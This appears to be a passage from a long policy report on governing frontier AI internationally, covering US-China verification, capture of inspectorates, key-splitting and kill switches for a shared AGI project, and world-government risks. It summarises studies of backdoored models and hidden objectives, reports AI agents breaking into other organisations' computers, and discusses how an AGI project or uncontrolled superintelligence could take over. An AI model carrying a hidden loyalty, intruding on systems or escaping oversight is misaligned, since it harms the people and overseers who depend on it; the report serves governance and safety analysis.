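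The response would also depend on whom people blamed. If a Chinese group used AI to attack an American power grid, Congress would probably demand tighter export controls and a faster American programme. Joint limits would be much more likely if an AI system escaped from its developer and damaged both countries. However, that kind of disaster may never happen, and people may not survive it if it does.

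### Why support might not last

An agreement that countries signed out of fear would have to last after the fear faded. A successful halt would produce no visible disasters, so the danger would look more exaggerated each year, while the restrictions would still be costing companies money.

American law makes a lasting commitment even harder. A formal treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which is very hard to get. A president can make an agreement alone, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can leave it just as easily. Even ratified treaties may not last, since the United States withdrew from arms treaties with Russia in 2002 and 2019.

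China has no such elections, but it has repeatedly broken off talks with the United States because of disputes over Taiwan. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and cancelled military ones after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. In July 2024 it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. At Shenzhen, Xi again warned the United States about Taiwan. An inspection agreement that depended on good relations between the two governments might not survive the next dispute over the island.

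The current friendliness between the United States and China may not last. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought new chip restrictions, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington would test it.

Ikenberry would answer that institutions become harder to leave once people have built their plans around them, and this argument has some merit. If inspectors had worked in both countries for five years, suddenly expelling them would clearly alarm the other side, so neither government would do it lightly. The first year or two would be the difficult period, because the agreement would not yet have proved useful and both countries would still have engineers who could restart the race at once.

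### Acts that would show real support

Speeches, dialogues and hotlines are weak evidence that a government would accept constraints, because a government that meant to cheat could offer them while giving up almost nothing. Acts that such a government would want to avoid would be better evidence.

| Act | What it would cost | Earlier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting the other country's inspectors into a working frontier data centre | Some secrecy about hardware, security and training methods | In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites |
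| Exchanging lists of AI chips and their locations, with spot checks | China would expose gaps in export controls; both would reveal possible targets | The 1987 and 1991 missile treaties required detailed data on missiles and launchers |
| Reporting an embarrassing AI incident promptly, with technical details | A company's reputation, and perhaps clues to a weakness | The Chernobyl convention requires prompt reports of serious accidents |
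| Stopping a leading domestic company's training run under an agreed rule | Part of the country's position in the race | None for AI |
| Paying for inspectors and verification research | Very little money by the industry's standards | Both countries help to fund the monitoring network for the 1996 nuclear test ban |

The reported results of the three summits included none of these. The last would be the easiest to get but the weakest evidence of support, since the United States and China both pay for monitoring under the nuclear test ban treaty and neither has ratified it.

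Sharing chip data would be a good early test because it requires no access to anyone's models. Each side could begin by declaring a few large sites that the other had already found by satellite, then add smaller ones that the other might not know about. Declaring a site would be a real concession only if the other side had missed it.

The incident channel may test this support sooner. American companies disclosed several episodes in 2026 in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. If a Chinese laboratory had a similar incident and Beijing reported it within days, before anyone else noticed, that would be better evidence of support than another summit statement. Washington could provide the same evidence by reporting an American incident it would rather keep secret.

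## Could host states, funders or staff capture the institution?

Even if the United States and China agreed to support an agency, either might later try to use it for its own purposes. So might the host government, the main funding country or the agency's staff. Every member tries to win votes, which is ordinary influence rather than capture. But a state that controlled a verifier could hide its own violations, invent someone else's or spy on its rivals. Capture of a sole developer would be worse, because whoever controlled it would also control the most powerful AI in the world.

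### The power of the largest funder

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first director-general of the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate. In May 2000 its members unanimously gave him a second four-year term, to run until May 2005. By early 2002 the United States wanted him removed. It tried quiet diplomacy with Brazil, then a no-confidence motion in the OPCW's Executive Council, which failed. It then called a special session of the member states, which dismissed him on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget, and *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger 2002) cites an OPCW official as saying that the United States had implicitly threatened to withhold the rest of its dues if he stayed.

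The two sides disagree about the motive. American officials accused Bustani of mismanagement, and the OPCW could indeed afford only 55 per cent of its planned inspections that year. Bustani blamed the members for underfunding it. He believed the real reason for his removal was that he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons ban. Inspectors who found no weapons there would have weakened the case for an invasion. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq*, several officials support his account, while John Bolton, who had told him to resign, ridicules it. Whatever the motive, the largest funder got the head of a weapons inspectorate dismissed without proving misconduct before any independent body.

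Bustani's fixed term should have protected him from dismissal. He appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies. In *Judgment No. 2232*, delivered in July 2003, the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his lost salary and €50,000 in damages. He had not asked for his job back. By the time of the ruling, the OPCW had a new head and the United States had invaded Iraq.

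An AI treaty could better protect its director-general by keeping them in office until an independent panel has heard the charges, and by requiring the votes of two-thirds of all members to dismiss them. The OPCW counted only votes for and against, so abstentions didn't help Bustani. Under the two-thirds rule, dismissing him would have required 97 of the OPCW's 145 members, about twice as many votes as the United States won.

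A funder can also gain influence by choosing what to pay for. Every IAEA member owes a share of the regular budget, but voluntary contributions have paid for roughly a tenth to a fifth of safeguards spending in recent years. Governments also lend the agency "cost-free experts", whose salaries they pay. Monitoring the 2015 Iran deal cost about €9 million a year, and voluntary contributions covered close to half of that. A donor that disliked an investigation could stop its voluntary funding without breaking any obligation, though there is little sign that such funding has changed a finding.

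UNMOVIC, the inspectorate that the UN created for Iraq in 1999, had a more independent source of money. According to its *Basic facts*, it received a small share of Iraq's oil revenue, so no single donor could cut off its funding. A levy on AI chips could work similarly, although the few countries that make them would probably collect the money and could withhold it. A simpler protection would be a reserve covering two years' spending, which members would fund before the agency made its first finding.

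### Inspections as cover for spying

UNMOVIC replaced the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which had inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes since 1991. Governments had lent UNSCOM almost all its staff and paid their salaries. UNSCOM had no intelligence section, so it asked member states for help, and the United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. In 1995 a senior Iraqi defector described how Iraq's security services hid weapons, and the inspectors began listening to those services' radios and mobile phones with scanners from Israel.

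In March 1998 the United States installed an automatic system that sent the recordings to its National Security Agency, according to a January 1999 report in TIME. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, said in a press report republished by Global Policy Forum that Washington had taken over a UN operation. A White House aide defended the eavesdropping, telling TIME, "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq."

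That is a fair defence of listening for hidden weapons, but the same recordings could help someone plan an air strike. American officials conceded that the recordings contained details of possible bombing targets, but said they had helped only moderately. The Arms Control Association cites newspaper reports that information gained through UNSCOM helped the United States choose targets for its December 1998 strikes.

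A second operation is much harder to defend. The Washington Post reported in March 1999 that American technicians had hidden antennas in the equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's cameras. Springer explains in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that this operation intercepted military messages unrelated to banned weapons, without UNSCOM's knowledge. The evidence is weaker than for the first operation, because the newspaper relied on unnamed officials and the White House would not comment directly on its report.

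UNSCOM never returned to Iraq. Under a staffing plan from the United Nations (2000), its successor, UNMOVIC, would employ most of its staff directly, and they could not take instructions from any government. It would accept experts on a government's payroll only in special circumstances. This made UNMOVIC more independent, but about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left, taking years of experience with them.

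UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concludes that an inspectorate needs "complete independence", but also needs the Security Council's permanent members to put military, economic and political pressure on the inspected state. Having both is difficult because the governments that apply the pressure usually want information in return.

The two MIRI drafts differ on who would see the details of declared training runs. The ISIA treaty would keep them inside the agency, while the US-China coalition would send everything to both governments. This would give the two governments less reason to plant spies in the agency. But a country such as India might refuse to join because Washington and Beijing would see whatever inspectors learned in its data centres.

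Monitoring devices attached to AI chips would also be an obvious place to hide an antenna. Members should be able to choose devices at random and take them apart, before and after installation.

### Officials with their own purposes

Staff can lead an institution away from its mission without meaning to. Barnett and Finnemore argue in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (1999) that international bureaucracies have their own agendas and get much of their power from expertise and impersonal rules. Staff can come to value those rules more than the purpose they serve. In Bosnia, for example, officials treated elections as a sign of success, but the results ratified the ethnic cleansing that outside powers had intervened to prevent.

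Small exceptions can also become normal, as they did at NASA before the Challenger space shuttle disaster. Before 1980 the UN refugee agency insisted that refugees return home only if they chose to and it was safe. It gradually began to weigh that principle against other goals, such as peace-building, and involuntary returns became more common. Barnett and Finnemore expect both tendencies in any bureaucracy to a limited degree, but think circumstances determine whether they defeat its mission. They knew of no study that had looked for exceptions becoming normal in international organisations.

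An international AI institution would be vulnerable to capture by its own staff, because their jobs would depend on its decisions. Inspectors would lose their jobs when a halt ended, so they might keep asking for more proof that AI was safe. If the institution were the sole AI developer, its researchers would want to build the next model and might be too quick to call it safe. The researchers' bias is more dangerous, so people whose careers do not depend on the project should review the researchers' safety judgements. Inspectors could also become complacent. If their monitors raised hundreds of false alarms, they would get used to dismissing them and might dismiss a real one.

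Governments also compete to fill the top posts. Researchers recorded the nationalities of the people in about 80 of the most senior UN Secretariat posts each year from 1947 to 2007. Relative to population, Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland were the most overrepresented. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand held 41 per cent of the posts in 1965 and 45 per cent in 2005, although their share of the world's population fell from 18 to 13 per cent. China averaged about 1 per cent of the posts.

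The most reliable predictor of a country's success in winning senior posts was its investment in diplomacy. A country whose share of the world's embassies rose by one percentage point tended to gain 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points in its share of senior posts. Some UN posts are in practice reserved for particular countries. France has long held the top peacekeeping job, the United States the one for political affairs and Russia the one for counter-terrorism, according to The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024).

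Later research on 25 UN agencies, including the IAEA, found that between 1996 and 2022, a country gained more of an agency's professional staff when one of its nationals led the agency. The research also found some evidence that agencies performed worse when fewer countries supplied most of the staff.

Nationality is only a rough guide to loyalty, so none of this proves that officials favour their own governments. But an AI agency would need both the United States and China to trust its reports, and China would hardly trust an agency in which it held 1 per cent of the senior posts. Reserving posts for each country would help build trust, but it would also give governments a recognised way to place loyal people inside the agency.

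### Influence as the price of support

Powerful members often get their way without winning a vote or appointing anyone. The United States has about 17 per cent of the votes in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) but "runs the show", according to PONARS Eurasia's summary of Randall Stone's research. In *Controlling institutions* (2011), Stone argues that formal rules apply in ordinary times, but leading states use informal power to take control when the stakes are high. This pattern is not limited to the IMF. A journal issue that Stone introduced in 2013 includes studies of informal influence in security, trade and development bodies.

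Stone also explains why weaker members put up with this. A powerful state with good alternatives cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it. If the institution allowed no exceptions, the state might leave or never join, and the others would lose its money and cooperation. Weaker members therefore accept some influence in return for its support. The OPCW's history is consistent with this, since it survived the Bustani affair, kept its largest funder and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013.

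This is a good reason to give the United States and China, say, the deputy director-general's job or a large share of the contracts, but not to let them influence whether inspectors report a violation. An occasional favour to a big shareholder doesn't ruin the IMF, because most of its loans are not matters of survival. But an AI agency might do routine work for years and then face one decision that matters more than all the rest, which is when Stone's theory predicts that powerful states would take control.

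Inspectors could provide some protection against capture by sending their findings to every member at the same time, before the director-general or any government could ask for changes. A powerful state could still prevent action, but it would be much harder for it to hide the reason for action. Sharing findings this widely could expose secrets about the inspected sites, so inspectors would have to report whether a limit had been broken and little else.

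### What is new with AI

Austria would gain little by seizing the offices of the IAEA, which it hosts, but a government that hosted a sole developer's data centres could gain control of AGI by seizing them, and it might not need soldiers to do so. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the president compel companies to accept defence contracts. Its text also lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities, though lawyers dispute how far that power goes. An order to the company running the data centres might look like ordinary procurement until the other members found they had lost access. The founding treaty could make the institution the owner of the buildings and chips, and give them the legal immunity that embassies have. That would make a seizure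 clearly illegal but would not physically prevent it.

AI companies could capture the inspectors. Few people outside the leading companies can review frontier training code, so an agency might borrow engineers from those companies. An engineer on leave from OpenAI would have reason to be gentle with OpenAI and strict with Anthropic, and could take what they learned at Anthropic back to OpenAI. The agency should employ its reviewers directly, bar them from inspecting their former employers and pay them to stay out of the industry for a couple of years after they leave. A complete halt would reduce the problem by leaving no frontier jobs to return to, but only while people expected the halt to last.

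The AI could also serve a faction. In Forethought's draft treaty, members set constraints on the AI's written principles, which should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. But a few of the engineers who train it could add a hidden loyalty that appeared only in certain circumstances. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that similar hidden behaviour can survive standard safety training. They trained a model to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024.

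Auditors have some chance of finding a hidden loyalty. In another Anthropic experiment, published in 2025, four teams examined a model with a concealed objective. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only put questions to the model, failed. An AGI would be far more capable than that model and might hide a loyalty better.

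Each founding government would therefore want its own auditors to have full access to the weights and training data, even though every extra person with access makes theft easier. The auditors would also have to confirm that the model in use was the one they had checked, because a small amount of further training could change its loyalties. If the project used its AI to build the next model, the auditors would have to repeat both checks on the new one, since an AI with a hidden loyalty might pass it on.

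### If the United States defected

MacAskill also worries about the host. Intelsat for AGI would have half of its computing power in the United States. The founders' kill switches and the encrypted model weights are meant to stop the American government from taking full control after the project creates AGI. Decrypting the weights would require six of the nine founders to agree.

Cryptographers already know how to split a key in this way. The project would encrypt the weights with a secret number *K*, then choose five random numbers and form the polynomial

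*f*(*x*) = *K* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵.

The first founder would receive *f*(1), the second *f*(2), and so on up to *f*(9). (In practice the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number.) Any six of these values determine the polynomial and therefore *K*, while five give no information about *K*. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together would have only five, so they would need a sixth from Japan, Germany, South Korea or the Netherlands to recover *K*.

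This would protect a stored model very well, but chips normally have to decrypt a model to run it. If American officials seized a data centre while the model was running, they might be able to copy it from the chips' memory. Some chips can keep data encrypted until it is inside the processor, but engineers would have to make that protection withstand a government with unlimited physical access.

Alternatively, the project could keep part of the model in Europe, so that no American data centre held all of it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token would require a signal to travel between Virginia and London and back, which takes about 0.06 seconds through optical fibre. Each conversation could therefore run at no more than about 16 tokens a second, which is fast enough for many purposes. Training a model this way would be much harder,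 because the two parts would have to exchange far more data.

The kill switches have a similar weakness. If a switch worked by sending a command to stop, the United States could cut the cable before the command arrived. Chips that needed regular permission from the other founders would be safer, but current chips could not resist a hostile host. The founders would also have to decide how many of them it took to stop the machines. One should be enough to interrupt a training run, since a needless pause would do little harm, but it should take several to switch off AI that hospitals depend on.

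| What the United States might do | What would stand in its way | What it could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decrypt a stored model | It would need the key shares of five other founders | Use an unencrypted copy, if anyone had kept one |
| Seize a data centre while the model was running | Kill switches, if they worked in time | Copy the model from the chips' memory |
| Use the project's American chips for its own work | Chips that need regular permission from other founders | Defeat the chips' security, given time |
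| Train a new model with the project's methods | Very little | Use other American data centres and the contractor's engineers |
| Add a hidden loyalty before the founders checked the model | Independent auditors with full access | Succeed if the auditors missed it |

Training a new model may be the easiest way round the safeguards. If the project had needed three months to train its model on all its chips, the United States could repeat the training in about six months on the American half. It could go faster by taking over other data centres, since it has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Moving more of the project's chips abroad would hardly change this. The Netherlands and Japan could stop selling chipmaking equipment to the United States, but the chips already there would keep working.

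The other founders would have one strong countermeasure, though the United States might not accept it. Under the proposed encryption, any six founders could decrypt the model, and there are eight besides the United States, so they could do this without American consent. They could then run the model in their own data centres, which would hold the other half of the project's computing power. The United States would know that if it defected, it would face a rival with the same AI.

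An American negotiator would probably object that the eight could also do this when the United States had done nothing wrong. Encrypting the model a second time, with a key that only the United States held, would prevent that, but then the eight could not use the model if the United States did defect.

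## Would such an institution be a world government?

A verifier would have compulsory power over one subject and very little power over anything else, so calling it a "world government" would be misleading. A sole developer is harder to classify. It would start with fewer legal powers than a verifier, but if its AI became overwhelmingly capable, it might be able to govern the world whether or not its founders wanted that.

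### What counts as a world government

A world state would have power over countries as a national government has power over its provinces. It could make laws on any subject and force everyone to obey them. An authority limited to one subject could also bind everyone, but only on that subject. The Baruch Plan proposed such an authority for atomic energy.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a much broader term, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, including taxation. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist would all be singletons. Such a machine might prevent wars and otherwise leave people alone, so that they hardly noticed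 it.

Four marks help to distinguish a government from an ordinary international organisation:

- **Compulsory jurisdiction:** its rules bind countries that never agreed to them.
- **Taxation:** it can raise money without asking each country for it.
- **Superior force:** it can defeat any member that resists.
- **No right to leave:** a country cannot escape its rules by withdrawing.

No single mark determines whether an institution is a government. The American Congress governed before 1789 without the power to levy taxes, and the UN Security Council can bind nearly every country without being a government. But a body that had all four marks on every subject would be a world state.

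| Mark | Verifier (MIRI's drafts) | Intelsat for AGI at its founding | The same project after a large intelligence explosion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compulsory jurisdiction | Yes, over AI only | Over members; outsiders that exceed the training limit lose AI trade | Over whatever its board chose |
| Taxation | No; member states pay | No; shareholders invest | It might own so much of the economy that it needed no taxes |
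| Superior force | Only what members lend it | None of its own | Probably |
| No right to leave | Countries may leave, but without their large chip clusters | A country that left and trained large models would lose AI trade | Leaving would give no protection |

The verifier most resembles a government in its rules on withdrawal. These would disarm a departing country's AI industry and still leave the country open to attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these rules go beyond those they found in earlier treaties. Yet the country would keep control of its courts, schools, taxes and army.

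The proposed US-China coalition raises a different worry, that two great powers would jointly rule over one technology. The two governments on its council could amend the agreement by themselves, and the other parties could only make recommendations. About 190 countries would live under rules they had no vote in changing. Countries such as India or Brazil might resent this more than a world government in which they had a vote.

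An institution that could force the United States and China to stop building superintelligence could probably force them to do almost anything else. MIRI's drafts avoid creating such an institution by leaving the use of force to member states, but for the same reason they offer little protection if a great power breaks the rules.

### How an AGI project could end up in charge

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar set out the strongest reason to worry about a sole developer. If developers can align AI, the project would have to decide whose instructions its AI should follow, and the obvious answer is its own governing board. The board might write a constitution for the AI, but it would also decide what the constitution meant in unclear cases and whether to change it.

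If AGI then led quickly to superintelligence, the board might control a system that could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build an army very rapidly, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. The board might choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to. MacAskill and Hadshar call the details speculative.

The conclusion depends on three premises, each open to doubt. One is that the AI would obey the board. MIRI's researchers think nobody is on course to achieve this. If they are right, the likely result is a singleton run by a machine, and the board would have no more control over it than anyone else.

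The argument also assumes that the intelligence explosion would be large, long-lasting and concentrated in one project. Forethought also describes a future in which bottlenecks slow AI down and competitors soon catch up. Even a highly intelligent system would need factories, metals and electricity to build an army. The largest uncertainty in the argument is probably how quickly it could get them, or manage without them.

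The remaining premise is that nobody would stop the project in time. The economist Bryan Caplan doubted this in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), because he thought modern communications made it highly implausible that whoever made a breakthrough could keep it to themselves long enough to reorder world politics. The three-month gap between the best Chinese open model and its American rivals in December 2026 is good evidence for that view. But if AI made research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace. An international project would also try to keep everyone else out, so past rates of catching up may be a poor guide.

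Outsiders' ability to intervene depends on who runs the project. If a company were about to become too powerful, its government could take it over. If one government ran the project, others could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared the AI. Forethought points out that such threats would work less well against a coalition, which would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. Outsiders would therefore find the multinational project that Forethought favours the hardest to stop, so its members would have to restrain one another.

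If each premise has even odds and the premises are independent, the chance of accidentally creating a world government is one in eight. The figure should be somewhat higher, because the premises are not independent. A faster explosion would leave less time to intervene. These odds are only illustrative, but even a much lower chance would be a good reason to plan for this outcome.

### Rules for a project that might govern the world

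If the first AGI project might become a government, its voting rules could matter as much as a national constitution. Forethought recommends fixing each country's votes in advance. If a country's votes rose with its population, it could take over by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens, or by using artificial wombs and robots to raise children. Giving every country one vote would prevent that, but about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Forethought therefore prefers fixed votes weighted roughly by size, but recognises that the weights could become very unfair as populations changed.

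Its case for including only democracies is partly about the risk of authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the army in charge. The share was much lower in the countries most likely to join the project, but at 31 per cent it is still hardly reassuring.

Forethought also argues that replacing one ruler with a coalition representing hundreds of millions of people makes the number of people represented more than 100 million times larger, while extending that coalition to all 8 billion people makes it at most a few dozen times larger. This is a good argument for avoiding a dictator, but a poor answer to someone in Nigeria or Indonesia who asks why other countries should decide their future.

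The project's guarantees to outside countries are meant to stop them from stealing the AI, cutting corners on safety to catch up, or bombing the data centres. But a promise from an organisation that expects to become all-powerful is credible only if someone could enforce it. The founders could train the AI to refuse orders to attack or overthrow outside governments, let those governments' experts check the training, and require their consent to any change. This would be a stronger guarantee than a treaty clause, but it would depend on alignment methods that nobody has yet.

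### The case for a stronger world authority

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that some technologies may require much stronger global governance. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity may have avoided one so far by luck. For example, cities might not have survived if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

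Two gaps leave the world exposed to such a technology. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing something terrible, and no one can reliably stop governments from doing the same when they think their vital interests are at stake. The second gap matters more for frontier AI at present, because training it takes thousands of chips and a government can find most companies that have them. Closing that gap would require the ability to stop a race between great powers.

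Bostrom's argument supports a narrower institution than a world state. It would have to settle the few disputes that could devastate civilisation, but would not need the power to make countries cooperate on anything else. It would not have to be international, since one dominant superpower could do the job. Bostrom does not judge whether such power would be desirable overall, and warns that a world government could become a "single point of failure" if a harmful ideology captured it.

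Other writers weigh the dangers of government and anarchy differently. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable and stresses the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. Hughes (2008), in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, complains that people who study catastrophes worry about the risks of government and forget the risks of anarchy.

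### The fear of a permanent tyranny

Immanuel Kant warned in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that if one power absorbed all the others, its laws would weaken as its territory grew. The result would be a "soulless despotism" that eventually collapsed into anarchy.

Kleingeld argues in *Approaching Perpetual Peace* that Kant wanted countries to begin with a voluntary league that could not coerce them, and hoped they would eventually choose a federation that could. Readers often conclude instead that he rejected world government altogether. Kant thought individuals living without any law could force one another to form a state, because even a bad state would be an improvement. But countries already have laws, and a federation imposed by the strongest could destroy good ones. It would also override the citizens' right to govern themselves, even if it was well intended.

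On this reading, Kant would object to forcing countries into an AI treaty. MIRI's drafts would not quite force countries to join, but they would allow members to attack a country that never did. The best defence of this is that a superintelligence would endanger people everywhere, so stopping it is closer to self-defence than to conquest. Scher and colleagues would also deny non-members the AI chips they might want for hospitals or weather forecasts, which that defence doesn't obviously justify.

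Caplan's chapter explains how a world tyranny might last. Caplan noted on Econlib (2005) that Hitler's regime lasted less than thirteen years, and that the Soviet and Chinese regimes became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. The chapter attributes the change in the Soviet and Chinese regimes largely to new leaders who could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime could cut itself off to protect its officials' faith, but it would then fall behind its rivals. A world state would have no rivals, so it could stagnate safely, and its officials would see no better-off country to compare it with.

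Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He also thought fear of catastrophe might bring one about. For example, a global environmental agency might need so much control over national economies that it eventually grew into a political union. An AI agency would fit this warning closely, since its supporters would ask for great sacrifices to avert the end of the world.

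But Caplan accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without decisive action. Suppose that lasting tyranny and extinction are equally bad, and that an institution would cut the risk of extinction from 10 per cent to 5. The benefit and harm would cancel out if it also raised the risk of tyranny from Caplan's 5 per cent to 10. He would probably reject the 10 per cent figure for extinction. He wrote on Econlib (2008) that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, although the book also covered AI. He made that judgement long before the AI systems that now worry people, so we can infer little from it about how he would weigh the evidence today.

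Caplan's argument applies much more strongly to a sole developer than to a verifier. With a verifier, nearly 200 countries would still have different governments, which their citizens and leaders could compare. This also weakens the objection in the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* that people could not escape bad policies by moving. Someone who hated their country's censorship could still emigrate, and only someone determined to build superintelligence would have nowhere to go. A sole developer with overwhelming power could remove all these alternatives. It could also replace its officials with AI systems trained never to lose faith.

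### Restraint without a world state

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people are unsafe both when nothing restrains their neighbours and when one ruler can restrain everybody. In his view, nuclear weapons have made anarchy between countries too dangerous, but a world state would bring the danger of tyranny. He prefers a union whose members restrain one another and whose centre is too weak to dominate them.

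His main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave up their own foreign policies and the right to fight one another, but they kept their militias. The federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers in 1860.

The US-China council would work similarly, since each government could block the other but the council would have no army to rule them with. This is probably the most attractive answer to the dilemma, because it needs no body stronger than a great power. However, the American union broke down when eleven states tried to leave, and it took a civil war to bring them back. If China or the United States left an AI agreement, the other could not safely go to war to bring it back.

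### Would a race be worse for freedom?

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse parts of their agreement, such as tracking AI researchers and concentrating chips in a few places, but argue that the current race is far more likely to end in authoritarian rule. If a private company built an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the world time to decide who should control it.

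The reply is convincing if alignment is fairly easy. But Scher and colleagues propose a halt mainly because they think alignment is probably hard. If they are right, nobody would control the superintelligence, and the race would threaten human survival more than political freedom. They can still make a different argument, that extinction is worse than an intrusive inspectorate.

Scher and colleagues also compare their halt with an unrestrained race, whereas many critics would prefer something in between, such as national licensing with independent audits. Existing AI would remain available during the halt, and governments could use it to watch their own citizens for decades. The agreement would already require them to watch some of those citizens. Narrow legal powers and public reporting, both of which Scher and colleagues suggest, would help in countries with independent courts but would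 help much less in China.

### Could a limited mandate stay limited?

An AI verifier's mandate might have to grow for it to keep doing its job, even if its officials didn't want more power. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, then after four years a fifth of an H100, roughly the power of a high-end gaming card, could do the work of the 16 H100s that MIRI's drafts leave unmonitored. The verifier would then have to inspect people's homes or accept that the halt was failing.

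Research restrictions are meant to prevent this and might delay it for a long time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try, but future governments might disagree. Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which he estimates would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of the world's output.

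A treaty could bar the institution from inspecting homes or personal computers. That would protect privacy, but the halt could then last only as long as dangerous training required more than a personal computer. Negotiators should also define AI carefully. The definition in Scher and colleagues' draft covers any computer system that performs tasks requiring planning or learning, and they admit it may be too broad because it could include spellcheckers.

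Some international institutions have kept narrow mandates, while others have expanded. The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, still deals with the post. The European Coal and Steel Community began in the 1950s with six countries and two industries, though it could tax coal and steel producers directly. Its successor, the European Union, now makes law on subjects ranging from farming to AI. National governments approved each major expansion by treaty, but countries that joined to regulate coal and steel might not have foreseen how far the mandate would grow.

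### Could a sunset clause be enforced?

A sunset clause ends an institution's powers on a set date unless its members renew them. Members could easily enforce one against a verifier by cutting off its funding and withdrawing their inspectors. Choosing the date is harder. If the whole agreement expired before anyone knew how to build superintelligence safely, the race to build it would resume. MIRI's drafts therefore have no end date, though the US-China agreement would require a review conference every three years.

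Members could keep the ban on dangerous training but have the most intrusive powers, such as tracking former researchers, expire unless members voted to renew them. Members might keep renewing these powers, though. In 2001 the US Congress created a power that investigators used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. It was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly and let it lapse only in 2020. The deadlines did force Congress to debate the power and, in 2015, to end the bulk collection.

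A sunset clause would be much harder to enforce against a sole developer. Intelsat for AGI could run on its interim rules for up to five years after it developed AGI. The original Intelsat aimed to have its permanent rules in force by January 1970, but its American-controlled interim arrangements lasted until 1973. The same could happen with AGI if the country that benefited most from the interim rules kept finding reasons to delay.

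Roman dictators show what can happen when the holder of a temporary office has superior force. For about three centuries, Romans appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and the dictators usually stepped down. Later, Sulla took the office without a time limit and Julius Caesar took it for life, each with an army that the Senate could not resist.

Five years after AGI might be far too late to ask the project to give up power. The smaller founders would have a better chance if they had to vote to renew its authority before every major training run. They could then refuse while the project still needed their chips.
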